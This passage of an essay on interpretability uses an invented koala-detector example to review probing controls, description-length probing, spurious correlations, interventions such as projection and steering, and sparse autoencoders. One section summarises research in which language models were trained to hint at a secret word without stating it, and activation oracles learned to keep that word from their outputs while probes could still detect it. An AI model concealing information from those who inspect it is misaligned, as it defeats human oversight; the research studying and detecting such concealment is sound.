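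A low score would be harder to interpret. Koalas look much alike, while wombats, herons and trout do not, so a probe could learn "koala" more easily even if the network has no koala feature. A fairer control would use random combinations of components, such as striped fur with a long tail and a pale nose. If probes learned these as easily as "koala", the koala result could be explained without a koala feature.

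Control tasks have had critics since they appeared. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need baselines but objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer. A control task is unlike real language because it always gives a word the same label, whereas "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the control can mislead. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5 percent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe itself. The species control has the same weakness, because if the network already groups photographs by species, the probe has little left to learn.

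Researchers still use random-label controls, and they now tend to design them to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original recipe of one random tag per word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state copied from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will let the model recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore uses two controls. One gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control.

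The same design would work for photographs from several zoos. If all the photographs from each zoo shared one random label, a high score would show that the probe can tell the zoos apart. If the koala labels were shuffled within each zoo, a probe could still learn which zoos have the most koalas, but nothing about the animals. Any additional accuracy from a probe trained on the true labels must come from something else in the photographs.

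### How many labels the probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for this. They imagine that Alice wants to send Bob a set of labels in as few bits as possible. Both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. A probe helps because labels that it predicts confidently and correctly take very few bits to send.

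In the version that is easier to run, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any help, at log₂K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both of them then train identical probes on that block and use these to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode the next block, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

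where t₁ is the size of the first block. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code, because it makes most of the blocks cheap.

As an invented example, suppose that half of 800 photographs show koalas. The first 50 labels take 50 bits to encode. With a probe on one layer, the next 50 take 0.6 bits per label, the next 100 take 0.4, the next 200 take 0.2 and the last 400 take 0.1. The total is 50 + 30 + 40 + 40 + 40 = 200 bits. With a probe on another layer, the same four groups take 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 bits per label, and the total is 315 bits. Both probes do equally well on the last 400 labels, but "koala" was easier to learn from the first layer.

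Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. In the network being probed, layer 0 represents words without their context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
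| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. This difference in bits held across ten probe designs, while accuracy ranked the two sets of tags in the wrong order in eight of them. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes unneeded neurons, gave the same result. Probes for real tags kept between 33 and 75 neurons in each of their last two layers, compared with 137 to 481 for random tags.

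The measure also distinguished ELMo from a version with random layers. For parts of speech, accuracy on the first layer was 97.8 percent for the trained model and 95.7 percent for the random one, a difference that is easy to overlook. The code lengths differed more, at 192,000 bits for the trained model and 294,000 for the random one.

Description length comes closer than selectivity to testing premise 3, because it estimates how much the probe had to learn from the labels. Voita and Titov take the total code length, subtract the bits needed to encode all the labels with the fully trained probe, and treat the remainder as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. If encoding the 800 labels with either of the invented probes takes 0.1 bits per label, or 80 bits in all, the remainders are 120 and 235 bits.

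In principle, the probe should need a shorter code if the layer already has a koala feature. In an idealized layer of 2,048 neurons with one feature per neuron, specifying the koala neuron takes 11 bits, while specifying three neurons, for ears, nose and fur, takes about 30. This difference of about 19 bits would be hard to detect in a total of 120, most of which comes from graded features and variation among the photographs. A short code therefore does not show whether the layer has a single koala feature or separate features for ears, nose and fur.

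*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* combines the two ideas. To check its results, it refits its probes on about a quarter, a sixteenth and a sixty-fourth of the labelled words, and each time subtracts the control probe's result from the real probe's.

### Leaves and branches

Koalas spend most of their lives in eucalyptus trees. Suppose 95 percent of the koala photographs show eucalyptus and only 5 percent of the others do. A probe that detected only eucalyptus would score 95 percent, even on new photographs from the same source.

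The controls described so far would not reveal that a probe is using the network's information about trees rather than about koalas. Leaves and branches are hard to recognize from raw pixels, a trained network represents them better than an untrained one, and a leaf detector learns the real labels much faster than random ones.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much probes depend on such associations, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and photographs from Broden, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. For each of the 148 objects, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it. They then ran the probe on more photographs without the object and collected 50 false positives, such as pictures without a horse that the "horse" probe classified as containing one. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary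 photographs without the object, and tested it on photographs that did contain the object.

The second probes were trained without any examples of their target, yet their average accuracy was 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes. They also pointed in similar directions to the ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds was 0.62, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

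One control for a koala probe is to collect photographs that it wrongly classifies as koalas, presumably many of empty eucalyptus trees, and train a second probe to detect those photographs. If the second probe detected real koalas nearly as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy would be poor evidence that it was detecting koalas.

However, some mistakes come from body parts that animals share, not from the background. Some pictures that a probe takes for horses may show cows, and a probe trained on cows would learn about legs, hooves and hide. The 74 percent therefore reflects both background and shared parts. The shared parts are almost as much of a problem for premise 3 as the background, because a probe that detects koalas by parts they share with other animals is relying on components.

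*Probing the Probes* proposes three measures to report alongside accuracy. The most informative is hard accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy when the background of each test photograph is replaced with a random picture that does not contain the object. Ordinary probes fell from 83 percent to 55 percent on this test, where guessing would give 50 percent. Some of the drop may be because an object pasted into a strange scene looks unnatural, but a probe that mainly detected the object should have kept more of its accuracy.

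A linear probe's total is a sum over positions in the picture, so the segmentation score can measure the share of the positive evidence that lies on the object itself. For ordinary probes, that share was only 16 percent. Maps of this evidence also showed something that accuracy could not, which is that probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph.

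The last measure, augmentation robustness, checks whether the probe's output stays the same when the experimenter flips a photograph, removes its colour, adds noise or changes its background. Every method scored above 0.9 out of 1, but a random direction would also score well. The score is high when the probe's direction is nearly at right angles to the direction in which these changes move the activation, and almost any two directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions.

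Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to train better probes. They trained some on the outlines of objects, so that the evidence had to come from the object itself. Those that also used the same weights at every position scored 73 percent on normal photographs and 61 percent on photographs with random backgrounds. They were less accurate than ordinary probes on normal photographs but more accurate with random backgrounds, although 61 percent is still a modest score.

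Koala researchers could do much of this by photographing equal numbers of koalas in eucalyptus, koalas elsewhere, eucalyptus without koalas, and scenes with neither. A detector that responded only to eucalyptus would classify exactly half of these photographs correctly. Matched pairs would be even better. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) makes such pairs from text by writing two passages on the same template, one with a concept such as envy and one without. A photographer could take a picture of a branch with a koala on it and another of the same branch after the koala had climbed down.

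### Amount and quality of the data

Matched photographs are expensive, so it matters how many a probe needs. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with eight image networks, six datasets and five kinds of probe. Accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at around 200 training examples. With 250, the probes reached on average 97.3 percent of the best accuracy measured.

These figures are for attributes relevant to the network's own task, such as a yellow belly for a network that identifies birds. Probes for irrelevant attributes needed more examples and still performed significantly worse. The researchers could compare the two only on traffic signs and synthetic pictures of trains, because they counted every attribute in the other datasets as relevant. Still, the comparison suggests that if a probe learned held-out koalas as quickly as it learned attributes the network needed for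 its own task, the network must already have had features well suited to koalas.

Training the probe on pictures from the network's own training set made no significant difference to the probe's accuracy, so those pictures can usually be reused. In the koala experiment, only the photographs of other things can be reused, because koalas are held out of the network's training set.

Wrong labels reduced accuracy more. Reversing 20 percent of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 9.3 percent of its value. Using the bird dataset's original labels, about 18 percent of which were wrong, lowered it by 13.1 percent. Nearly all of the errors in the original labels marked an attribute as present when the photograph did not show it. Koala photographs can be mislabeled in the same way. If a wildlife park labels every picture from the koala enclosure "koala", including those where leaves hide the animal,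 the probe learns to answer "koala" when it is given a picture of leaves.

The choice of dataset can change what researchers think a network represents. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) used two photograph collections separately to assign a concept to each of 123 neurons in the same network. For 69 neurons, the two collections gave very different concepts, and only 7 of those 69 responded strongly to both concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that probing can identify only concepts that researchers have defined precisely enough to label. To label koalas, researchers have to decide whether a toy, a statue or a single visible paw counts.

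### The argument from computational work

All these controls are ways to find reasons to distrust a probe, but a good argument for trusting probes comes up in discussions of whether language models do hidden reasoning. If a probe reliably gives the answer to a problem that takes far more computation than the probe can do, that shows the network has done the computation.

As an extreme, imaginary example, take a very large number n that is the product of two primes, p and q, with p the smaller. Suppose a linear probe on a language model's activations could reliably give the remainder when p is divided by 3. There is no obvious way to find this remainder without factoring n, since the remainder of n shows only whether p and q have the same remainder. The probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations, which cannot factor large numbers, so the model must have factored n or done something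 equally hard.

The argument allows for the model to represent p in some form other than the remainder, from which the probe could get the remainder in one more step. If a problem takes ten layers of computation, the network may have done nine and the probe the tenth. People who make this argument claim only that the network did nearly all the computation.

Recognizing koalas is hard in the sense that a weighted sum of pixels would probably do it badly, as it did for furriness, and engineers tried for decades to write programs that recognize animals. If the pixel probe fails on varied photographs and a linear probe on the activations succeeds, the network does most of the computation needed to recognize koalas. This part of the argument is sound, and it explains why a good probe result always has some value.

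But doing "nearly all the work" doesn't establish premise 3, because the dispute is about whether the network also does the last step, combining the features to identify a koala. As in the three-feature example, a probe can do this itself if the network represents the ears, nose and fur.

The usual objection to the argument is that a network may be computing something that only correlates with the answer. This objection is weak for factoring, where nothing easy to compute is known to correlate with the remainder of p, but strong for koalas. Eucalyptus leaves, grey fur and the outline of a round animal in the fork of a tree all correlate with koalas, and a network could have learned to detect each of them without any koalas in its training data.

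To apply this argument to koalas, an experimenter would need a test that is hard to pass using only the animal's component features and the scenery. The test set would include photographs of koalas in unfamiliar places and of other grey animals with round ears in eucalyptus trees. If accuracy stayed high as the experimenter removed each correlated property, the network would probably have computed something specific to animals of this shape. That result could still be a by-product that no later layer uses, and no accuracy test, however well controlled, can show whether it is.

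## Whether the network uses what the probe reads

An accuracy test measures only the probe's output. To learn whether the network uses koala information, an experimenter has to deliberately change that information inside the network, which is called an intervention, and observe the network's own outputs. The network uses the information if its outputs change more than they would after an equally large change to something unrelated.

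A network trained without koalas has no koala score, so any effect of altering its koala information has to appear in its scores for other categories. Because the network might label one koala "wombat" and the next "sloth bear", the experimenter records all the scores for a set of koala photographs, alters the koala information in a middle layer, runs the later layers, and records the scores again.

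Harding's test for use is whether the system gets worse at its task. But every label this network can give a koala is wrong, so there is no accuracy to lose. The experimenter can instead measure how far the outputs move, for example with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the network gives category i before the change, and qᵢ is the probability afterwards. D is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

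### Removing a direction and adding it

The simplest way to remove what a linear probe detects is projection. Divide the probe's weights w by their length to get a direction v of length 1, and replace each activation z with

z′ = z − (z·v)v

The dot product z·v is how far the activation extends along v, and the formula subtracts that amount. Afterwards z′·v is zero for every photograph, so the probe gives them all the same answer.

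In the invented layer with neurons for round ears, grey fur and a large dark nose, the koala readout had weights (3, 2, 4). This weight vector has length √29, or about 5.39, so the unit vector v is roughly (0.56, 0.37, 0.74). The koala photograph with z = (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) has a component of 1.32 along v. Subtracting that component from z leaves z′ = (0.17, 0.31, −0.28).

Suppose this network computes its "sloth bear" score with weights (2, 0.5, 3) and its "wombat" score with weights (1, 3, 1). Before the removal, the koala scores 4.3 for sloth bear and 4.0 for wombat. Afterwards it scores −0.35 for sloth bear and 0.82 for wombat, so the label changes to "wombat". If these were the only two categories, the probability of "sloth bear" would fall from 57 to 24 percent, and D would be 0.26.

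The network evidently uses something along v, but it has no koala feature. The direction v is a mixture of ears, fur and nose, and the sloth bear score depends on all three. The same removal also lowers the grey cat's sloth bear score from 0.95 to −0.69. If the network had a koala feature with its own direction, at right angles to the others, removing it would change the scores of koala photographs but not the cat's. The experimenter therefore has to test other animals as well as koalas.

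Steering adds the direction instead of removing it:

z′ = z + αv

The number α sets the strength. Removing a direction tests whether an output depends on it, and steering tests whether adding more of it is enough to change the output. Beckmann and Queloz relied on steering when they cited the model that called itself the Golden Gate Bridge. An experimenter could add the koala direction while the network processes photographs of cats and see whether their scores move towards those koalas usually get. The scores would move that way in the three-neuron layer, because steering adds ears and a nose.

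### Information that a network does not need

The case for intervening rests partly on evidence that probes can find information a network had no reason to use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks were trained only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. The researchers then tested whether probes could tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of network, the probes were right 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent when the same type had been trained on mixed tenses.

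The design is close to the koala experiment, since a probe could pick out present-tense sentences in a network whose task had included none. This was largely because the networks had started from word embeddings trained on a large body of other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of network from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent, where guessing would give 50. This is one more reason to start from random weights when training a network without koalas.

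Earlier training cannot explain everything, though. In a further experiment, networks determined whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings as noise, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well, but the probe found less of the noise in them. A network with spare capacity can evidently carry information it doesn't need, and image networks usually have plenty of spare capacity.

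In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, to measure directly how much the model uses them. Projecting out one probe's directions is seldom enough, because a new probe can often find the property along other directions. They therefore trained a probe, projected out its directions, trained another on what remained, and continued until a probe did hardly better than always giving the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts words. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly.

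| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words correct afterwards | Words correct after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
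| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase more accurately than a word's grammatical relation, but removing information about phrase boundaries did not harm BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removing a property.

The last column shows how much damage comes from deleting directions of any kind. Removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-number activations destroys nearly everything, so we learn little about grammar from the result for grammatical relations. For the 45 parts of speech, the 44-point gap between the two kinds of removal is much better evidence.

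Elazar and colleagues also restored the removed property by attaching its label to each activation and retraining only the layer that predicts words. Word-prediction accuracy recovered to 92.7 percent for the 45 parts of speech but only 73.8 percent for grammatical relations. Removing grammatical relations must have removed other useful information too.

### Sensitivity to a concept

A gentler intervention moves the activation only a very small distance. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained a linear classifier to separate, say, striped pictures from random ones, and called its direction v a concept activation vector. They then asked how fast the network's score for a category, such as zebra, rises as the activation moves along v:

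S = ∇h(z)·v

Here h is the function the later layers apply to z to compute the zebra score, and ∇h(z) lists how sensitive that score is to each number in z. The summary measure, called the TCAV score, is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accepted a concept only if its TCAV scores differed consistently from 0.5. In two standard image networks, stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines, although neither "striped" nor "red" was one of the networks' output categories. An experimenter could therefore train a koala vector and measure how sensitive the "wombat" and "sloth bear" outputs are to it on koala photographs.

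In the invented network, S is 3.5 for sloth bear and 2.4 for wombat on every photograph, so both categories get the highest possible TCAV score of 1, again because of the ears, fur and nose. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, found a similar effect with artificial pictures of coloured shapes. When red and triangles often occurred together, their vectors became entangled, and the score of red for the category "striped triangle" went up. Schut also found that a concept's vectors are inconsistent across layers, so a sensitivity measured in one layer may not hold in the next.

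*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* applies the same idea to the network's training loss. Its measure, Concept Energy, compares the share of the loss's sensitivity that lies along a probe's directions with the share expected for the same number of random directions. It then subtracts the result of the same comparison for a control probe with random labels. The study followed two sizes of a language model through 19 stages of training. For 11 of 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger, Concept Energy first peaked before probe performance rose most steeply.

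For parts of speech, Concept Energy peaked early in training and then declined, while probes generally kept improving. An accurate probe on a finished network may therefore detect something that mattered more to the loss earlier in training. An experimenter can't compute this loss for a koala photograph, because none of the network's categories is the correct label. They can compute it for photographs of bears and sloths, and so test whether the koala direction helps the network tell bears from sloths.

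### Concepts that overlap

Koalas, round ears and eucalyptus leaves often appear in the same photographs, so a method that tests one concept at a time may attribute the effect of one to another. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) analyses the concepts together. The researchers label a set of pictures for many concepts and for the outcome that the network predicts. They then find the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of neurons that vary together most strongly, subtract both, and repeat with what is left.

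Within each combination, the concept with the largest weight gets credit for all the variation it can explain. Each following concept gets credit only for what the concepts before it could not explain. The shares of all the concepts, plus the unexplained share, add up to 1 in every layer.

To check the method, Rane and colleagues inserted a picture of a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions. They trained ten networks to recognize skin cancers, adding the lens to anywhere from 0 to 90 percent of the melanoma pictures. ICON's measure of the lens's importance at the output rose from about 0 to 43 percent of the total for all the labelled concepts and outcomes. They then took the network trained without the lens and tested it on sets of pictures in which the lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated. That network could not have learned to rely on the lens, and ICON's figure for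 the lens was less than 1 percent in the last two layers. The linear probe's figure rose as high as 12 percent because the probe was responding to the correlation in the test pictures.

Both kinds of network carried information about the lens in their early layers. The information faded before the output in the network trained without the lens, but persisted to the end in a network trained on data where the lens appeared in 40 percent of the melanoma pictures. A probe placed only in an early layer could have missed this difference.

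Rane and colleagues also examined a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60 percent accuracy. Using ICON, they attributed the network's last layer mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53 percent, close to guessing.

An experimenter could label photographs for ears, fur, nose, eucalyptus and "koala", then test whether "koala" explains anything that the other labels do not. The result would not be decisive, because the rule for sharing credit could give a weak koala feature's share to a strong feature for ears, or the ears' share to "koala" if it had the larger weight. Rane and colleagues describe their method as observational and recommend following it with other tests. Variation also doesn't establish use, since a later layer can depend on a direction that barely varies and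 not use one that varies a lot.

### Where a probe's score comes from

If the koala probe's score depends on separate features for ears, fur and nose, we should be able to trace the score back to them. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) do this for language models. They replace part of each layer with a transcoder, which approximates that part's output as a sum of many features, only a few of them active at once. Transcoders are similar to the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to find features without labels. The team can then follow each feature's influence forward to a target, such as a probe's score.

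Other researchers had usually traced influence to the next word that the model would produce. Palit and colleagues also traced it to the score of a probe. The two can differ, as when a harassment report quotes an insult and the model simply continues with "removed". For each prompt they drew up both graphs, deleted features that appeared in only one of them or in both, and measured the results. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, they found:

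| Features deleted | Toxicity probe's score | Prompts with a changed next word | Truthfulness probe's score | Prompts with a changed next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next word's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

More than half of the toxicity score thus depended on features that could be deleted without changing the next word. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separate machinery to encode a concept and to generate its output. Part of this separation follows from the design, because they chose the first group of features for being absent from the next word's graph. Deleting the features in both graphs lowered both probes' scores the most and often changed the next word, which is another reason for caution. In a second model,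 Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph had almost no effect on that probe's score.

The traces also showed which features contributed to the probes' scores. Much of the toxicity score came from two features in the first layer, one for insults to people's intelligence and the other for strong swear words and slurs. For truthfulness, the most informative feature responded strongly to place names, and a typical false statement put a capital in the wrong country. These features look more like components of toxicity and truthfulness than like the concepts themselves. A trace of a koala probe might likewise lead to features for ears and noses, and it would also show which of those features contribute to "sloth bear".

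### A hidden word and the output head

A language model's last step, the output head, is also a linear readout. It uses a table of weights to turn the final activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary. A probe and the output head can therefore give different results from the same activation, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) describes a case in which they do.

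Researchers trained copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle trained on the activations of a model hiding "leaf" became worse at detecting "leaf".

When the hiding models gave hints, a linear probe on a late layer of this oracle identified the secret word, out of five, 93 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The oracle's own output head, applied to the same layer, typically ranked "leaf" around 8,800th in the vocabulary for the models that hid it. In an oracle trained on the unmodified model, "leaf" ranked about third, and the probe was about as accurate as in the first oracle.

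Bersia and Gaintseva then cancelled the changes that training had made to particular groups of layers in the oracles. Cancelling the changes to layers 18 to 23 restored the probability of the secret word the most. Some information about the word had evidently survived, and those layers had kept it from the output.

Bersia and Gaintseva's probes on the hiding models themselves are harder to interpret. These were more than 98 percent accurate in every test, even when the model was working out 15 times 27, a task that didn't require its secret. Bersia and Gaintseva call the probe "deliberately coarse". They trained and tested it on activations pooled from the same 20 trained copies and the original model. Since each copy had only one secret word, the probe could have identified the word by recognizing the copy from some side effect of that copy's training. They acknowledge this, but also report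 that probes transferred between copies trained in different ways. The probes on the oracles have the same weakness, because their training and test examples came from the same ten hiding models.

A better test would keep whole copies out of the probe's training, just as a koala probe needs test photographs from a zoo that it did not train on. In the comparison with the output head, a low rank for "leaf" is informative because the head has weights for "leaf". An image network trained without koalas has no weights for "koala", so its failure to output "koala" is not evidence of what its activations contain.

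### When an intervention misleads

Removal can damage other features, as it did in the three-neuron layer. Random directions are a weak control for this, because they rarely overlap with ears or noses as much as a koala probe does. A stricter approach is to subtract from v whatever the known components account for, and remove only the rest:

v⊥ = v − (v·c₁)c₁ − (v·c₂)c₂ − (v·c₃)c₃

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are directions for ears, fur and nose, adjusted to have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. Palit and colleagues separated the directions of their four concepts in much the same way. In the three-neuron layer, nothing would remain of v. If the layer had a fourth neuron for koalas and the probe relied on it, v⊥ would point along that neuron. Removing it might then change the scores for koalas and not those for cats, which would be good evidence that the network uses something specific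 to koalas. The remainder also contains every component that the experimenter forgot to list, however, and a forgotten feature for round bodies in the forks of trees could give the same result.

An intervention can also create activations that the network never produces. After the projection, the koala photograph had a value of −0.28 for its nose. A layer that sets negative sums to zero cannot output a negative number, so the later layers received an input that never occurred in training, and their response may be weak evidence of how they normally work. Steering carries the same risk, which grows with α.

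Replacing the value along v with one from a real photograph is safer. The grey cat's value is 0.46, and giving the koala that value instead of its own 1.32 produces (0.42, 0.48, 0.07), which contains no impossible numbers. The sloth bear score falls to 1.29 and the wombat score to 1.94, so the label still changes, and this time the odd nose cannot be the reason. However, values that are each possible may still form a combination that no actual animal would produce.

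The result is hardest to interpret when the network's performance does not change. Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a network does its task equally well while a property is suppressed, it does not need the property. But it can still use that property when it is available. If two neurons both track dark noses and the probe relies on one of them, the later layers can use the other after the first is removed. Palit and colleagues cite evidence that several distinct circuits in a language model can perform the same task.

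The network may also have used the information before the layer where the experimenter removes it. Elazar and colleagues suggest this explanation for their result on phrase boundaries. That result also depended on whether they hid the word that BERT had to predict. When they hid it, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

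Repeated projection removes any copy that a linear probe can find, but it misses information in a form like the mallard's exclusive-or. An experimenter can check for this by training new koala probes on the layers above the removal. Everything in those layers comes from the altered activation, so if a new probe succeeds there, the removal was incomplete. In that case, unchanged scores for "wombat" and "sloth bear" would not show that the network ignores koala information.

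## Looking for a koala feature without koala labels

The interventions so far all start from a koala probe, whose direction depends on an experimenter's labels. Such a direction may exist even in a network that does not itself group koalas together. Other methods divide a network's activations or weights into parts without using any labels. If one of those parts responded to koalas and almost nothing else, labels could not have created it, and it would support premise 3 in a way that no probe can.

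### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that an experimenter trains on the activations of the first. Like the linear representation hypothesis, it treats an activation z as a sum of m feature directions (a), each multiplied by its strength (s):

z ≈ s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_m a_m

Nobody specifies the directions in advance. Training finds them by repeating five steps:

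1. Take the activation for one photograph.
2. Compute a strength for each of the m features as a weighted sum of the activation, and set negative strengths to zero.
3. Keep the k largest strengths and set the others to zero.
4. Multiply each remaining strength by its feature's direction and add up the results, which gives a reconstruction of the activation.
5. Measure the squared distance between the reconstruction and the original, and adjust the weights and directions slightly to reduce it.

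The limit k makes the autoencoder sparse. Without it, the autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly by using one direction per neuron (and its opposite, for negative values), which would teach the experimenter nothing.

Suppose the autoencoder has one feature along each neuron of the invented layer, for round ears, grey fur and a large dark nose. If k is 3, it uses all three features and reconstructs the koala photograph, z = (0.9, 0.8, 0.7), exactly. If k is 1, it keeps only the ear feature and reconstructs (0.9, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13.

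After training, the experimenter can check whether any feature matches koalas, using two measures:

precision = koala photographs with the feature active / all photographs with the feature active

recall = koala photographs with the feature active / all koala photographs

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs show koalas. A feature that is active on 90 photographs, 81 of which show koalas, has a precision of 90 percent and a recall of 81 percent, which makes it a good candidate for a koala feature. A feature for round ears might be active on 95 of the koala photographs and 855 others, which gives it a recall of 95 percent but a precision of only 10 percent.

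This check uses koala labels too, but it takes much less information from them than a probe does. Choosing one of 32,000 features takes about 15 bits, while a probe on a layer of 768 neurons has 769 numbers to fit. Even so, with that many features, some can match the labels by luck. If each feature were active on a random half of the photographs, about 31 would match the labels of ten photographs perfectly. The experimenter should therefore choose the feature on one set of photographs and measure its precision and recall on another.

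### 32,000 features of a vision model

DINOv2 is an image network from Meta that learns without labels. During training, a student network processes crops of a photograph with some patches hidden, while a teacher network processes crops of the same photograph with nothing hidden. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. Training brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's.

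In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one version of DINOv2. This version divides a photograph into 256 patches and computes an activation of 768 numbers for each patch and for each of five extra tokens that belong to no particular patch. The autoencoder had 32,000 features, at most eight of which could be active for each token, and was trained on about 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Its reconstructions accounted for more than 88 percent of the variation in the activations.

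The researchers then examined which features matter for three tasks that people use DINOv2 for. A linear readout's total is a weighted sum, so they could divide it among the features:

w·z ≈ s₁(w·a₁) + s₂(w·a₂) + … + s_m(w·a_m)

The average size of each term measures how much that feature contributes. Readouts that classify photographs used a wide range of features. The 50 most important features for readouts that outline objects were all active along edges and contours. Readouts that estimate distance relied on features for perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture.

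An experimenter could divide a koala readout the same way to see whether its total came mostly from one feature or from separate features for ears, fur and noses.

Some of the features seem specific to one kind of animal. In a summary of the study, Fel and colleagues write that two features tend to dominate for each ImageNet category. One is active on the object itself. The other, which they call an "Elsewhere" feature, is active everywhere except on the object, but only when the object is in the picture. They illustrate Elsewhere features with rabbits, foxes and cats. To find out what these features depend on, they hid random parts of each picture thousands of times. Hiding the animal reduced the feature's activity the most, even though the feature was active only in the patches around it.

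A koala's Elsewhere feature would be active on branches and leaves, so an experimenter who mapped its activity might wrongly conclude that it detects eucalyptus. The experimenter could discover the mistake by hiding the koala and checking whether the feature is still active.

The rabbit feature is the best evidence so far that a network can form a feature for a kind of animal without labels. But Fel and colleagues used labelled categories to pick it out of the 32,000 features. It may also be active on hares and guinea pigs, and testing it on photographs of those animals would show whether it is specific to rabbits.

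### Koalas in DINOv2's training images

DINOv2's training images included koalas. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 142 million pictures that contains all of ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million pictures that includes the thousand standard categories, koala among them. The researchers also searched the web for 32 similar images for each training photograph in those thousand categories. This added about 41 million pictures, or roughly 41,000 per category, and many of those found for koala photographs presumably show koalas.

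Of the three pretraining conditions, DINOv2 therefore falls under the one with unlabelled koala images, so finding a koala feature in it would not show that a network trained without koalas has one.

Oquab and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to excluding koalas from training. They trained one large network on all of ImageNet-22k and another on the same dataset without the thousand standard categories. They fitted linear readouts for those thousand categories on both networks. The readouts were right 85.9 percent of the time on the first network and 85.3 percent on the second. On ImageNet-A, a set of especially difficult photographs, the gap was wider, 73.5 percent against 70.3 percent.

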